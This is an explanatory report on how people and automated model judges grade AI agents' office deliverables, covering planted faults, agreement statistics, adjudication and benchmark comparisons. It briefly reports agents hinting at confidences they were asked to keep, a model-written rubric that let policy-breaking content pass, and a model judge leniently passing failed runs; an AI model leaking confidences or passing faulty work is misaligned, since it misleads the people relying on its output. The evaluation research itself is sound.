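Other results are less encouraging. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, a burst of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planted faults are still worth including because they show how often graders miss things, which a second opinion doesn't.

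A team can use that miss rate to correct its results. Suppose graders reject 10% of an agent's deliverables, and on test files they reject 60% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones. The true share of faulty deliverables is then roughly (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02), or about 14%. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the agent's own. The team also has to keep planted files out of the agent's score and make sure nobody sends one to a client.

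Planted faults can also show when a grader needs a break. *Thinking is Bad* reports that software inspectors find fewer errors when they rush or work too long. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Neither source gives a session limit that suits every kind of file. A team could start with short sessions and lengthen them as long as graders keep finding planted faults at the same rate. A tight time limit on each deliverable, however, encourages the rushing that makes inspectors miss errors.

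### Rules on graders' use of AI

Graders may turn to an AI model for help, even unasked, and they may adopt its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 hard questions, 76 of which the model had answered wrongly. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

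Whether a mistake is too harsh or too generous may matter too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the existing mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair one if they believed an AI had set it than if they believed a colleague had. When it was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference. Human reviewers might therefore be less likely to overturn an AI's unfair rejection of good work than a colleague's.

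Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's opinion didn't help overall in Schlicker and colleagues' study. The researchers gradually reduced the accuracy of the heart-sound aid from 90% to zero. Participants' accuracy with the aid fell from 81% to 58%, and those who had first made their own classification did no better overall. Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting. The first classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, but accuracy fell when participants revised them.

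Graders can preserve their first verdicts by judging each requirement unaided and recording the result before they use AI to look for faults they missed. They should check the file itself to confirm any fault the AI reports before changing a verdict, and record the change separately. A model judge should be tested against the unaided verdicts, because a grader who has consulted a similar model may repeat its mistakes.

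## How far graders agree, and what the figure means

A single grader may miss a fault or apply a standard nobody else holds, so researchers usually have at least two people grade the same work and report how often they agree. The main published figures run from 71% for GDPval to an alpha of 0.994 for part of EvoCowork. These figures are on different scales, and readers can't compare them without knowing how researchers calculated each one.

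### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. When graders reject nearly everything, as in the first Remote Labor Index tests, raw agreement can be high even if they never look at the work. Two people who each accept 4% of deliverables at random will agree 92% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

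kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two sets of 100 outputs below have the same raw agreement.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 85 | 45 |
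| Both graders fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each grader passes 90 outputs. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second set, each grader passes half, chance agreement is 25% + 25% = 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

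The graders disagree about ten outputs in each set, but failures are much rarer in the first. There, A failed ten outputs, and B also failed only five of them. In the second set, A failed 50, and B also failed 45 of them. Anyone relying on these graders to catch faulty work has good reason to prefer the second pair. Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the graders in the first set agreed to fail two of the disputed outputs, one that only A had failed and one that only B had failed, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.59.

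Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings would differ. The first set contains 180 passes and 20 fails, so two random ratings differ 18.1% of the time, and alpha is 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.181) = 0.45. Alpha for the second set is 0.80. With two graders and pass-or-fail ratings, alpha is nearly the same as kappa, but alpha also works with any number of graders, including panels where different people grade different outputs.

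Alpha can also account for the order of grades. Suppose graders mark each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The ordinal version of alpha counts "satisfied" against "partially satisfied" as a smaller disagreement than "satisfied" against "not satisfied". If the two extreme grades are equally common, a disagreement between neighbouring grades counts a quarter as much as one between the extremes. *Exposía* (2026), a study of scores for students' research proposals and peer feedback, favours measures that respect the order of the grades for this reason. It also reports how the scores are distributed wherever one grade dominates.

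Some researchers find kappa too harsh when one verdict dominates, so they use Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in such cases. For the first set above, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged individual points from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's point was correct. Kappa was 0.12, which is "slight" agreement by the usual labels, while AC1 was 0.81, which is "almost perfect".

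The same figures imply that each scientist accepted about 90% of the points. When one rejected a point, the other also rejected it only about one time in five. AC1 reflects how often the scientists agreed overall, while kappa reflects how poorly they agreed on rejections. For near misses, the rejections matter most, so a study of graders should publish the full table of verdicts to let readers calculate either measure.

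### What the main studies report

| Study | What two graders judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two deliverables is better | 70.8%, with half credit for a tie against a win | Not given |
| Barres and colleagues | Single checks | 90.4% | Kappa 0.61 |
| Barres and colleagues | Whole runs | 73.9% | Kappa about 0.48, from the pass rates |
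| Liu and colleagues | Single requirements in agents' output | Not given | Alpha 0.969 to 0.994 |

GDPval scores an expert's verdict as 1 if they preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement is 1 if they pick the same winner, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. Patwardhan and colleagues average this over every pair of experts who graded the same deliverable, then over deliverables.

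The 70.8% is therefore not the share of pairs who gave the same verdict. The share who disagreed could be anywhere from 29%, if no expert called a tie, to 58%, if every disagreement was between a tie and a win. By the same formula, the graders who compared AI deliverables for the Remote Labor Index would score 75.5% instead of 56.9%, because most of their disagreements were between a winner and a tie. That would put them slightly above GDPval's experts.

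Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa or alpha, saying that these are less directly applicable to ordered scores. That is a weak reason, since alpha has an ordinal version. Correcting for chance agreement would probably lower the figure a good deal. If experts preferred the human's work 60% of the time, preferred the model's 30% of the time and called a tie 10% of the time, two experts answering at random in those proportions would score 55% on GDPval's formula. The 70.8% figure would then be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

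Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models, whose work, the paper notes, is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. Some of the difference also comes from chance, because when nearly every verdict goes the same way, graders who gave verdicts at random in the same proportions would still mostly agree. As models approach the human standard, raw agreement should therefore fall even if the experts grade as carefully as before.

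CoworkerBench's figures follow the same pattern as the first worked table. Reviewers passed about 86% of the checks, so they would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Their raw agreement of 90.4% therefore gives a kappa of 0.61. When one reviewer failed a check, the other also failed it about two-thirds of the time.

### How EvoCowork's audit worked

Liu and colleagues describe their audit in enough detail for another team to repeat it. They started with 1,440 scored outputs from six combinations of model and harness, and drew 60 for each of the benchmark's four kinds of task: presentations, documents, spreadsheets and packages of several files.

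Each group of 60 contained 15 outputs from each of four levels of difficulty. Within each level, the researchers sorted outputs into four bands by their automatic score (zero, up to 33, up to 67, and up to 100) and took at least two from every band that contained any outputs. They filled the remaining places in proportion to each band's size. They kept outputs that scored zero, including those with missing files, because a mistake by the automatic judge would matter most there. They took no more than two outputs from any task.

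Each kind of task had a panel of three people with professional experience of the relevant software. None of them had adapted the sampled tasks or worked on the automatic judges. Nobody sat on more than two panels, so at least six people took part.

Before the audit, all the graders scored the same eight outputs, two of each kind, and discussed the wording of the rubrics. The researchers then discarded those scores. In the audit itself:

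1. Two of the three panel members graded each output, with the pairs rotating so that everyone worked with everyone else.
2. They received the instruction, the source files, the output and the rubric, in random order and with any revealing file names removed.
3. They marked each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, added notes, and submitted their grades before seeing the other person's.
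4. Where they disagreed on a requirement, the third panel member decided it.

This produced 480 independent ratings. The researchers were right to calculate alpha from these before the third person settled any disagreements, since adjudicated verdicts would agree perfectly by construction. Alpha was 0.969 for presentations, 0.981 for spreadsheets, 0.983 for packages and 0.994 for documents.

### Why the figures are so far apart

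The most obvious explanation is that the graders answered different questions. A GDPval expert combines accuracy, layout and style into a single preference, and two experts can see the same faults but weigh them differently. An EvoCowork grader decides whether a workbook has a live formula in a particular place.

Combining requirements into one verdict lowers agreement, even when none of them is a matter of taste. In CoworkerBench, the same reviewers judging the same runs agreed on 90.4% of checks but on only 73.9% of whole-run verdicts. A run passes only if every check passes, so a single disagreement can change the verdict. The drop is smaller after correcting for chance, from a kappa of 0.61 to about 0.48, because reviewers passed most checks but only about half of the runs, which makes chance agreement more likely on checks. A team that plans to pass or fail whole deliverables should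 report agreement at that level too.

Graders who share a rubric can still disagree widely. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people marked 171 answers with the same list of criteria. They gave exactly the same score only about 45% of the time, and were often several levels apart. Exact matches are hard to reach on a scale with many levels, but rounding can't explain gaps of several levels. The quality of the rubric also matters. In *RubricBench* (2026), people compared pairs of responses using rubrics written by humans or by a model, and struggled with the model's poorer ones.

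Calibration probably helps graders agree, and EvoCowork's graders calibrated on eight practice outputs. But the study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from calibration.

The sample also matters, because alpha rises when the sample contains both very bad and very good work. Outputs in EvoCowork varied widely even before sampling. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 80 to 85 points on the easy tasks, depending on the harness, and 2 to 9 on the hardest. The audit widened the spread a little, since easy and hardest tasks make up 40% of the benchmark but half of the sample. Missing files have a particularly large effect. Depending on the configuration, 10% to 56% of runs lacked at least one required file, and if a missing file had ten requirements, two graders could easily agree on all ten.

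But the spread of grades only partly explains the high alphas. If the decisions were split evenly between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", an alpha of 0.969 would mean that graders contradicted each other on about 1.6% of requirements, and 0.994 would mean 0.3%. If every disagreement were between neighbouring grades, those shares would be about four times as large. In a sample where 95% of requirements were satisfied, 1.6% disagreement would give an alpha of a little over 0.8. EvoCowork's graders therefore disagreed very rarely, and the spread of grades in the sample raised alpha further.

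The team's separate review of its tasks supports this reading. Two people again graded independently on the same three-point scale, but most of the material was sound, and some questions required more judgment, such as whether an instruction was ambiguous. The reviewers reached the same overall verdict on 92 of 96 tasks, but alpha for their individual judgments was lower, at 0.86. Because the material and the questions both changed, it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

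A team that grades its own agent's work can expect agreement closer to that in the task review than in the audit. A good agent's deliverables are mostly sound and differ in small ways, and people find small differences hardest to agree on.

### Some failures are easier to agree on

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes agents make in scientific research into 45 types. Three experts independently labelled 50 complete records of agents' work, including the code, data and final reports. The researchers then refined the categories and repeated the exercise. In the fifth and last round, agreement reached a kappa of 0.85.

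Graders agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence than on those that required a judgment about the agent's thinking. In one report, an agent stated that a pruned neural network used about 596 picojoules of energy, while the agent's own results file gave 1,191.4. Anyone can confirm the mismatch by opening both files. But to confirm that an agent settled too early on a narrow set of hypotheses, an expert has to decide which others a good researcher would have considered, and the files don't list them. For this reason, Fei and colleagues treat their findings about shallow reasoning and failure to change plans as less certain.

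The experts reached 0.85 after a long process, and by the fifth round they had helped shape the definitions they were applying. Another group applying the finished categories to new work might not match that figure.

Barres and colleagues found a similar gap. Their reviewers agreed on 78.8% of checks about keeping confidences and 91.3% of the rest. Agents often hinted at a secret while declining to share it, and reasonable people can differ over whether a colleague would have taken the hint. Agreement on office files is likely to vary in the same way. Two graders should nearly always agree on whether a slide has fewer than 40 words, and less often on whether "the driver on route 7" identifies someone. Reporting agreement separately for each type of requirement shows which types need better wording.

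### Settling disagreements

When graders disagree and a study needs one verdict per output, researchers usually take a majority vote, bring in a third grader, have the graders discuss the output, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to accurate graders.

Majority voting works well when each grader is usually right. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But it works badly on near misses, because most graders may overlook the same fault. For example, each grader might have a 40% chance of finding a hidden fault and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound output.

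| How the team decides | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.7% |
| Two graders, with a third voting afresh if they differ | 35% | 0.7% |
| Two graders, with a third checking the evidence if they differ | 64% | 0.25% |
| Reject if any of three graders objects | 78% | 14% |

A majority vote rejects fewer faulty outputs than one grader working alone. If one of three graders opens the speaker notes and finds a driver's name that shouldn't be there, the two who didn't look will outvote them.

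Adjudication avoids this only if the third person sees the evidence. If they grade the work afresh, they are casting the deciding vote, and the results are the same as for a majority. The 64% figure holds only if the third person always recognises a real fault once someone has pointed it out, and dismisses false alarms just as reliably. The first two graders should therefore record the slide, cell or paragraph where they found each fault. Adjudication still misses the 36% of faulty outputs that both graders passed, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. These figures also treat graders' mistakes as independent. People tend to miss the same faults, so the real gains from adding graders will be smaller.

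Discussion can resolve the large majority of disagreements. In CoworkerBench, reviewers first judged the checks individually, then saw the model judge's ruling, and then talked to each other.

| Stage | Raw agreement | Kappa | Checks on which the two reviewers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's ruling | 90.4% | 0.61 | 90 |
| After seeing it | 94.0% | 0.76 | 56 |
| After discussion | 98.7% | 0.95 | 12 |

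By the end, the reviewers agreed on every check in 150 of the 157 runs that two people had read. Some of this agreement may be conformity. More than a third of the disagreements disappeared when the reviewers saw the same ruling from the model, before they had discussed anything with each other. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the rulings can only have moved the reviewers' answers towards the model's.

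Another count from the study suggests that discussion undid some of the model's influence. Working alone, both reviewers had contradicted the model on 20 checks. That number fell to six after they saw its rulings and returned to 20 after discussion. Those may not be the same 20 checks, but reviewers who had given way to the model were evidently willing to overrule it again once they compared reasons. The risk in discussion is that the more senior or more confident person wins. A study should keep the original verdicts and publish the agreement before discussion, because the later figure measures how well people reach a consensus.

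The statistical approach goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Start with a provisional verdict on every output, such as the majority's, and estimate how often each grader passes faulty work and fails sound work.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be faulty, giving more weight to accurate graders.

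The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose 20% of outputs are faulty. Grader A rejects 90% of faulty outputs, B and C reject 40% each, and all three wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. If A rejects an output and B and C pass it, the majority verdict is a pass. But A's rejection is 18 times as likely for a faulty output as for a sound one (0.90 ÷ 0.05), while each pass from B or C multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.63 (0.60 ÷ 0.95). Together, the three verdicts raise the odds of a fault from 0.25 to about 1.8, a probability of about 64%.

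The method needs many outputs per grader. If someone has graded only 20 deliverables, three of them faulty, there is very little data for estimating how many faults they miss. The method also assumes that graders make their mistakes independently. If most of them never open the speaker notes, it can rate them as accurate and the one who reports drivers' names in them as unreliable. Planted faults protect against this, since the team already knows the right answers.

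### Errors, ambiguities and differences of standard

All of these methods produce a verdict without showing why the graders disagreed. There are three common reasons, and each needs a different response.

The first kind of disagreement comes from plain error. One grader fails the parcel company's briefing because the notes contain a driver's name, and the other passes it because they didn't open the notes. They agree once the second grader sees the name.

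An ambiguous requirement is different, because showing people the file doesn't help. Both graders can see seven slides, including a title slide, and still disagree about whether the deck has the six that the director asked for. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher applied communities' rubrics to AI-made images without having worked with those communities, and agreement with the other annotator varied widely between objects. Some criteria were too vague, and the researcher took one to forbid any embellishment, which its designer had not meant. Outvoting the researcher would have left the wording just as misleading for the next grader, so the remedy is to rewrite the requirement and regrade everything that depended on it.

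Finally, graders may agree about what is in the file and what the requirement means, and still hold different standards. Two finance directors may differ on whether a board briefing can leave out last year's figures. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases, working from the same reference solutions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. Some of that difference comes from dividing the same demands more finely, but the researchers expected variation because grading open-ended cases is partly subjective.

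If there is no single right answer, adjudication only replaces two people's standards with a third person's. When one manager will use the work, that manager should decide. When many people will use it, the split is a finding, and readers learn more from "two of three experts would accept this" than from "accepted".

A team can usually find out why two graders disagree by asking them two questions. The first is what evidence in the file supports each grade. If one grader's evidence changes the other's mind, the cause was an error. If not, the second question is what the requirement means, in each grader's own words. If their answers differ, the requirement is ambiguous. Otherwise, the graders hold different standards. The CoworkerBench reviewers settled 78 of their 90 disagreements, which suggests that most were errors or misreadings, although some reviewers may have given in.

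### Why agreement doesn't make a verdict right

When two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a check that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. In CoworkerBench, two reviewers disagreed on 9.6% of checks, so if every check has a right answer, their average error rate was at least 4.8%. It could be much higher, because both may be wrong on checks where they agree.

Suppose 100 decks must not include drivers' names, but 10 have one in the speaker notes. Two graders look only at the slides, so they both pass all 100 decks. Their raw agreement is 100%, but they missed all ten faulty decks. Kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. If a careful grader replaces one of them and finds all ten names, agreement drops to 90%, although the grading has improved.

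The practices that raise agreement can also spread a mistake. A calibration session or a shared rubric can teach every grader the same wrong reading of a requirement. *RubricBench* describes a model-written rubric that put literal obedience to the request above safety, which led to the acceptance of content that broke policy. Graders who followed that rubric faithfully would agree with one another while wrongly accepting such content.

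High agreement on a clear requirement is still useful, since graders who can't agree on it can't all be measuring the same thing. But agreement is a poor target, because a company that pays graders for matching the majority, or drops those who often differ from it, will tend to lose thorough graders, such as those who open the speaker notes. Before dropping anyone, the company should check whether the faults they reported were real.

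## Where automated checks and model judges differ from people

Programs can grade far more deliverables than people can, so teams want to know how much of the grading they can automate. Researchers usually test a program by comparing its verdicts with those of people who graded the same files. They count each disagreement as a false pass or false fail by the program, even if the people made the mistake.

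### How a program reaches a verdict

A deterministic check compares a property stored in the file with its expected value. Suppose an instruction asks for footnotes numbered with lowercase letters. The property checker that Park and colleagues wrote for WordEval opens the agent's document in Word, reads the footnotes' number format, and compares it with the format in a reference document where Word has made the same edit. It also compares some properties that the edit should not have changed, such as the number of paragraphs. The document passes only if every comparison succeeds, with small tolerances for positions on the page. When a comparison fails, the checker reports the property and both values, so a person can confirm the fault quickly.

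WordEval's page-similarity program compares images of the agent's document and the reference using SSIM, a measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 when two images are identical. The researcher chooses a threshold, and documents that reach it pass. Nobody has to write separate checks for each task.

A model judge reads the instruction and some version of the deliverable, then gives a verdict, usually with reasons. *FINCH* (2025), a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting jobs drawn largely from the files of the energy company Enron, prepares the evidence for its judge. When the job is to edit a workbook, software lists the cells the agent changed and the cells that change in a reference answer. It adds the table headers and takes screenshots of the affected sheets. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then passes or fails the work in a single reply.

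A judge with tools works more like a human grader because it can open the file, run code on it and decide what to inspect next. Park and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, as this kind of judge. It had the instruction, the original document and the edited one, but not the reference.

### Five methods on the same Word documents

Three people judged each of 303 edited documents. Park and colleagues excluded 41 that Word couldn't open or that had an invalid internal structure, and four that had no majority verdict. The majority passed 167 of the remaining 258 and failed 91. Excluding the broken files made the comparison more demanding, since almost any method can reject a file that won't open.

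| Method | False passes, of 91 | False fails, of 167 | Same verdict as the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property checker | 5 (5.5%) | 28 (16.8%) | 87% |
| Word's Compare feature | 2 (2.2%) | 100 (59.9%) | 60% |
| Page similarity of at least 0.99 | 41 (45.1%) | 27 (16.2%) | 74% |
| Page similarity of at least 0.999 | 7 (7.7%) | 46 (27.5%) | 79% |
| Model judge with tools | 11 (12.1%) | 20 (12.0%) | 88% |

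The property checker's main weakness is rejecting work that people accept. One likely cause is that it compares each document with a single reference, while the human graders were told to pass any valid way of making the edit. For example, Opus 5 put an invisible character into "sin x", so the equation looks right but its stored text differs from the reference, which can lead to a false fail. Other false fails may be real faults that the graders missed, such as picture effects that Word lists although the file lacks the image layer for them. The totals don't show how many of the 28 false fails were of each kind.

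The checker's five false passes may come from damage to properties that weren't on its list. When the researchers ran the reference documents for all 303 cases through the checker, it accepted every one, but it could still reject other correct answers.

Page similarity had many false passes at the lower threshold because some faults don't appear in an image, and a small visible fault barely changes the score of an otherwise identical page. A correct edit can also fail if it pushes the text below it down by a line, because every line that moves differs from the reference. Even at the stricter threshold, page similarity had more false passes and more false failures than the property checker. Word's Compare feature had the fewest false passes because it treated most differences as errors, and it rejected all 13 correct SmartArt edits.

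The model judge agreed with people about as often as the property checker did, but its mistakes were more evenly split between false passes and false fails. It had six more false passes than the checker and eight fewer false fails, though these differences rest on few cases and another sample could easily change them. The judge had no reference, so it was freer to accept an unusual solution. It also had no list of properties to go through, which makes a wrong setting easier to overlook.

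A judge with the same error rates can be useful for one agent and nearly useless for another. In this sample, 93% of the documents the judge accepted were sound, partly because 65% of all documents were. If an agent produced sound documents only 10% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 55% of the documents it accepted would be faulty. If the agent produced sound documents 95% of the time, about 72% of the documents the judge rejected would be sound. A team therefore needs to reassess how far to trust a pass or a fail whenever its agent improves.

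### Spreadsheets, documents and packages

Liu and colleagues compared scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. For each of the 240 outputs in the EvoCowork audit, they calculated a human score out of 100 from people's decisions on each requirement, using the automatic judge's weights. They then measured how far the automatic score was from the human one. They had also tested the automatic judges by checking that a reference solution got full marks and that an empty folder or a set of corrupted files got zero.

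| Kind of task | Average gap between automatic and human scores | Tasks where an empty folder got exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 3.8 points | 45% |
| Packages of several files | 7.4 points | 100% |
| Documents | 8.5 points | 88% |
| Presentations | 9.6 points | 100% |

The spreadsheet checks did worst in the software tests. In 15 of the 60 spreadsheet tasks they gave some credit for an empty folder, and in another 18 they gave it a negative score because they applied penalties to work that didn't exist. Yet their scores were closest to people's, while the presentation judges passed every test and their scores were furthest away. Four kinds of task are too few to establish a general pattern, but they do show that passing such tests doesn't guarantee agreement with people. This makes sense because the tests use only perfect and worthless outputs, and most of what agents produce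 lies in between.

Spreadsheets may be easier to score because many of their requirements concern a value or formula in a known cell. Presentations are harder partly because a model's rating of their appearance makes up 30% of the score on tasks with visual scoring. That can't be the whole explanation, since document scores include no such rating and differed from human scores almost as much.

An average gap of 9.6 points matters less for ranking agents than for judging one deck. If the errors are random, most cancel out over 60 presentations, leaving an uncertainty of roughly 1.5 points in an agent's average. That is still more than the 1.2 points separating three of the four harnesses that ran Claude Sonnet 5 on presentations. If the program consistently favours one harness's way of building slides, the errors don't cancel. The gap on complete work may also be larger than 9.6 points, because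 the audit included outputs with missing files, which people and programs can easily agree to mark as zero.

*FINCH* had people pass or fail the work of two commercial agents. Its judge agreed with them on 82.1% of the jobs done by ChatGPT with GPT 5.1 Pro and 90.2% of those done by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second figure is higher partly because people passed only a quarter of Claude's work, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them 75% of the time. The reported rates imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.63 for ChatGPT's work and 0.75 for Claude's.

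For both agents, people had rejected about a quarter of the jobs that the judge passed. The overall pass rates differed much less. The judge passed 41.9% of ChatGPT's jobs, against 38.4% for people, and 29.1% of Claude's, against 25.0%. On Claude's work, the judge wrongly passed about 12 jobs and wrongly failed about five, so a team that compared only the pass rates would see a difference of about seven jobs and miss that about 17 verdicts were wrong.

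Some of these mistakes came from the model, which overlooked small numerical or visual errors in large workbooks and took some instructions too literally. Others came from the surrounding pipeline, which couldn't process some damaged workbooks and uncommon file formats, so work that a person could open and read counted as a failure.

### Slides

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, combined code and model judges in a separate scoring program for each of 120 PowerPoint tasks. Code checks facts such as whether the agent changed other slides. A model handles questions with no single right answer, such as whether a new title suits the slide. The program divides its checks into critical ones, which cover the core of the request, and non-critical ones, which include style and unrequested changes. Where a task has both, the score is:

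score = critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average), with a minimum of 0

An agent that does everything requested but fails every non-critical check still scores 0.7. This gives credit for partial progress, but altering slides the user wanted left alone lowers the score by at most 0.3. The benchmark's success rate, however, counts only perfect scores.

To test the scoring, the benchmark's annotators made two to four versions of the finished deck for each of 30 tasks, ranging from no progress to perfect completion. The scores matched the intended order with a Kendall's tau of 0.77 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship), which means they put roughly 88% of pairs in the right order, leaving ties aside. Decks made to represent different levels of completion are probably easier to rank than agents' work, where a near miss may differ from a perfect deck by one digit. But Gandhi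 and colleagues fixed the problems that the exercise revealed before they tested any agents.

*PPTArena* (2025), a benchmark of edits to 100 presentations, uses separate judges for how well the agent followed the instruction and how good the result looks. The first reads a list of the differences between files and gives a score from 0 to 5. The second scores screenshots. For a tenth of the benchmark, 25 experts also gave their own scores without knowing which system had made the edits.

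| | Following the instruction | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts (Pearson's r) | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Examples where most of five repeated runs gave the same score | 78% | 95% |

The model judges were less reliable on instruction fidelity than on appearance. A model can judge a slide's appearance from one image, but to judge fidelity it has to check the file against each part of the request.

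The evidence a judge receives can greatly change its scores. Without the list of file differences, the average score for following the instruction rose from 2.36 to 3.76. *PPTArena* treats the higher score as too lenient, which is plausible because the judge can't mark down an error it can't find. But the experts were generous too, giving the same agent 3.86 on their sample, while the judge with the file differences gave it 2.57 on the whole benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the judge was too strict. The correlations can't show whether it was either, because subtracting a point from every score would leave them unchanged.

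*VLM-SlideEval* helps to explain these errors. It found that models that read images were poor at extracting exact details from slides and couldn't reliably recover the order of a shuffled deck, although they did better with the content of a single slide. A judge working from screenshots might therefore miss a slightly misplaced label, or a conclusion that comes before its evidence. In *DrawAI* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn pictures into editable PowerPoint objects, a model judge matched the consensus of five experts on 93% of decisions about formulas but only 80% of those about tables. The experts also agreed with one another least about tables, so the judge's lower agreement there is probably due in part to tables being harder to grade.

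### Can a judge that agrees like a person replace one?

People often argue that a model judge can replace a person if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, because a team that relies on one grader already tolerates that much disagreement. The argument works if everyone's mistakes, including the judge's, are independent and a wrong pass is as likely as a wrong fail. Two graders who are each right on 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts will then agree 82% of the time, and a judge that agrees with each of them 82% of the time must also be right 90% of the time.

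Real grading rarely meets those conditions, because most work may be sound and people miss many of the faults in the rest. For example, two graders might each review the same 1,000 deliverables, 100 of them faulty, and each reject 60 of the faulty ones and 45 of the sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, they agree about 87% of the time. A program that passes everything catches no faults, yet it agrees with either grader 89.5% of the time. Its kappa is zero, so anyone who cites agreement as grounds for replacing graders should also report kappa, or the rates of missed faults and wrongly rejected sound work.

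The model judge in GDPval falls short of human experts even on raw agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues built it on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons as their experts. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit given when one side called a tie. Chance accounts for much of both figures, so the five-point gap understates how far the judge falls short. If chance agreement was about 55%, as in the earlier example of how experts' preferences might be distributed, the judge achieved only about two thirds of the experts' improvement over chance.

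Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably. The judge had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and struggled with sounds other than speech. They still recommend comparison by human experts and don't consider the judge a full substitute.

CoworkerBench provides better evidence for replacing human reviewers with a model judge. Before reviewers saw any of the judge's rulings, they agreed with it on 93.1% of checks (a kappa of 0.71) and with each other on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.61). Barres and colleagues required the judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to quote its evidence, and a program looked up every quote. The result depends on the detailed checks the judge worked from, since most models that judged the workdays without those checks missed more than half of the failed runs.

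*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from model judges and human nonexperts with expert scores on essays and answers about biology. In several cases, the best judge was at least as close to the experts as the nonexperts were, though the group of nonexperts was small. The researchers, from the policy institute RAND, recommend using such judges to replace or supplement nonexpert graders, after checking them against experts in the field.

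The researchers also found that judges did better with one overall rubric than with separate criteria. This seems to conflict with the case for grading requirements one at a time. But an essay's score often reflects an overall impression that its parts don't add up to, whereas a grader can check whether a deck has six slides without considering anything else. A team grading office files should test both approaches on its own work before choosing the simpler one.

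Replacing one member of a panel with a model judge is different from replacing the whole panel. A second person catches some of what the first one missed, but having the same model grade the work again helps much less. CoworkerBench's judge graded 1,057 runs three times each and gave the same overall verdict on 98.1% of them.

A judge from another model family might be a better second opinion. Barres and colleagues tried one on 60 runs, and it agreed with their judge on 96.6% of checks. The kappa was 0.89, well above the 0.71 between their judge and individual reviewers. The two models may have made fewer mistakes than people did, or they may have made the same mistakes as each other. Their agreement can't show which, so someone still has to compare both with carefully established human verdicts.

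### Leniency towards failed work

After the CoworkerBench reviewers had discussed their disagreements, the judge matched their consensus on 97.8% of checks. By then, the reviewers had seen its rulings, which may have raised the figure. In the 150 runs where the reviewers agreed on every check, the judge's overall verdict matched theirs 142 times. It passed the other eight, which the reviewers had failed. If the judge were equally likely to err in either direction, all eight errors would go the same way less than 1% of the time.

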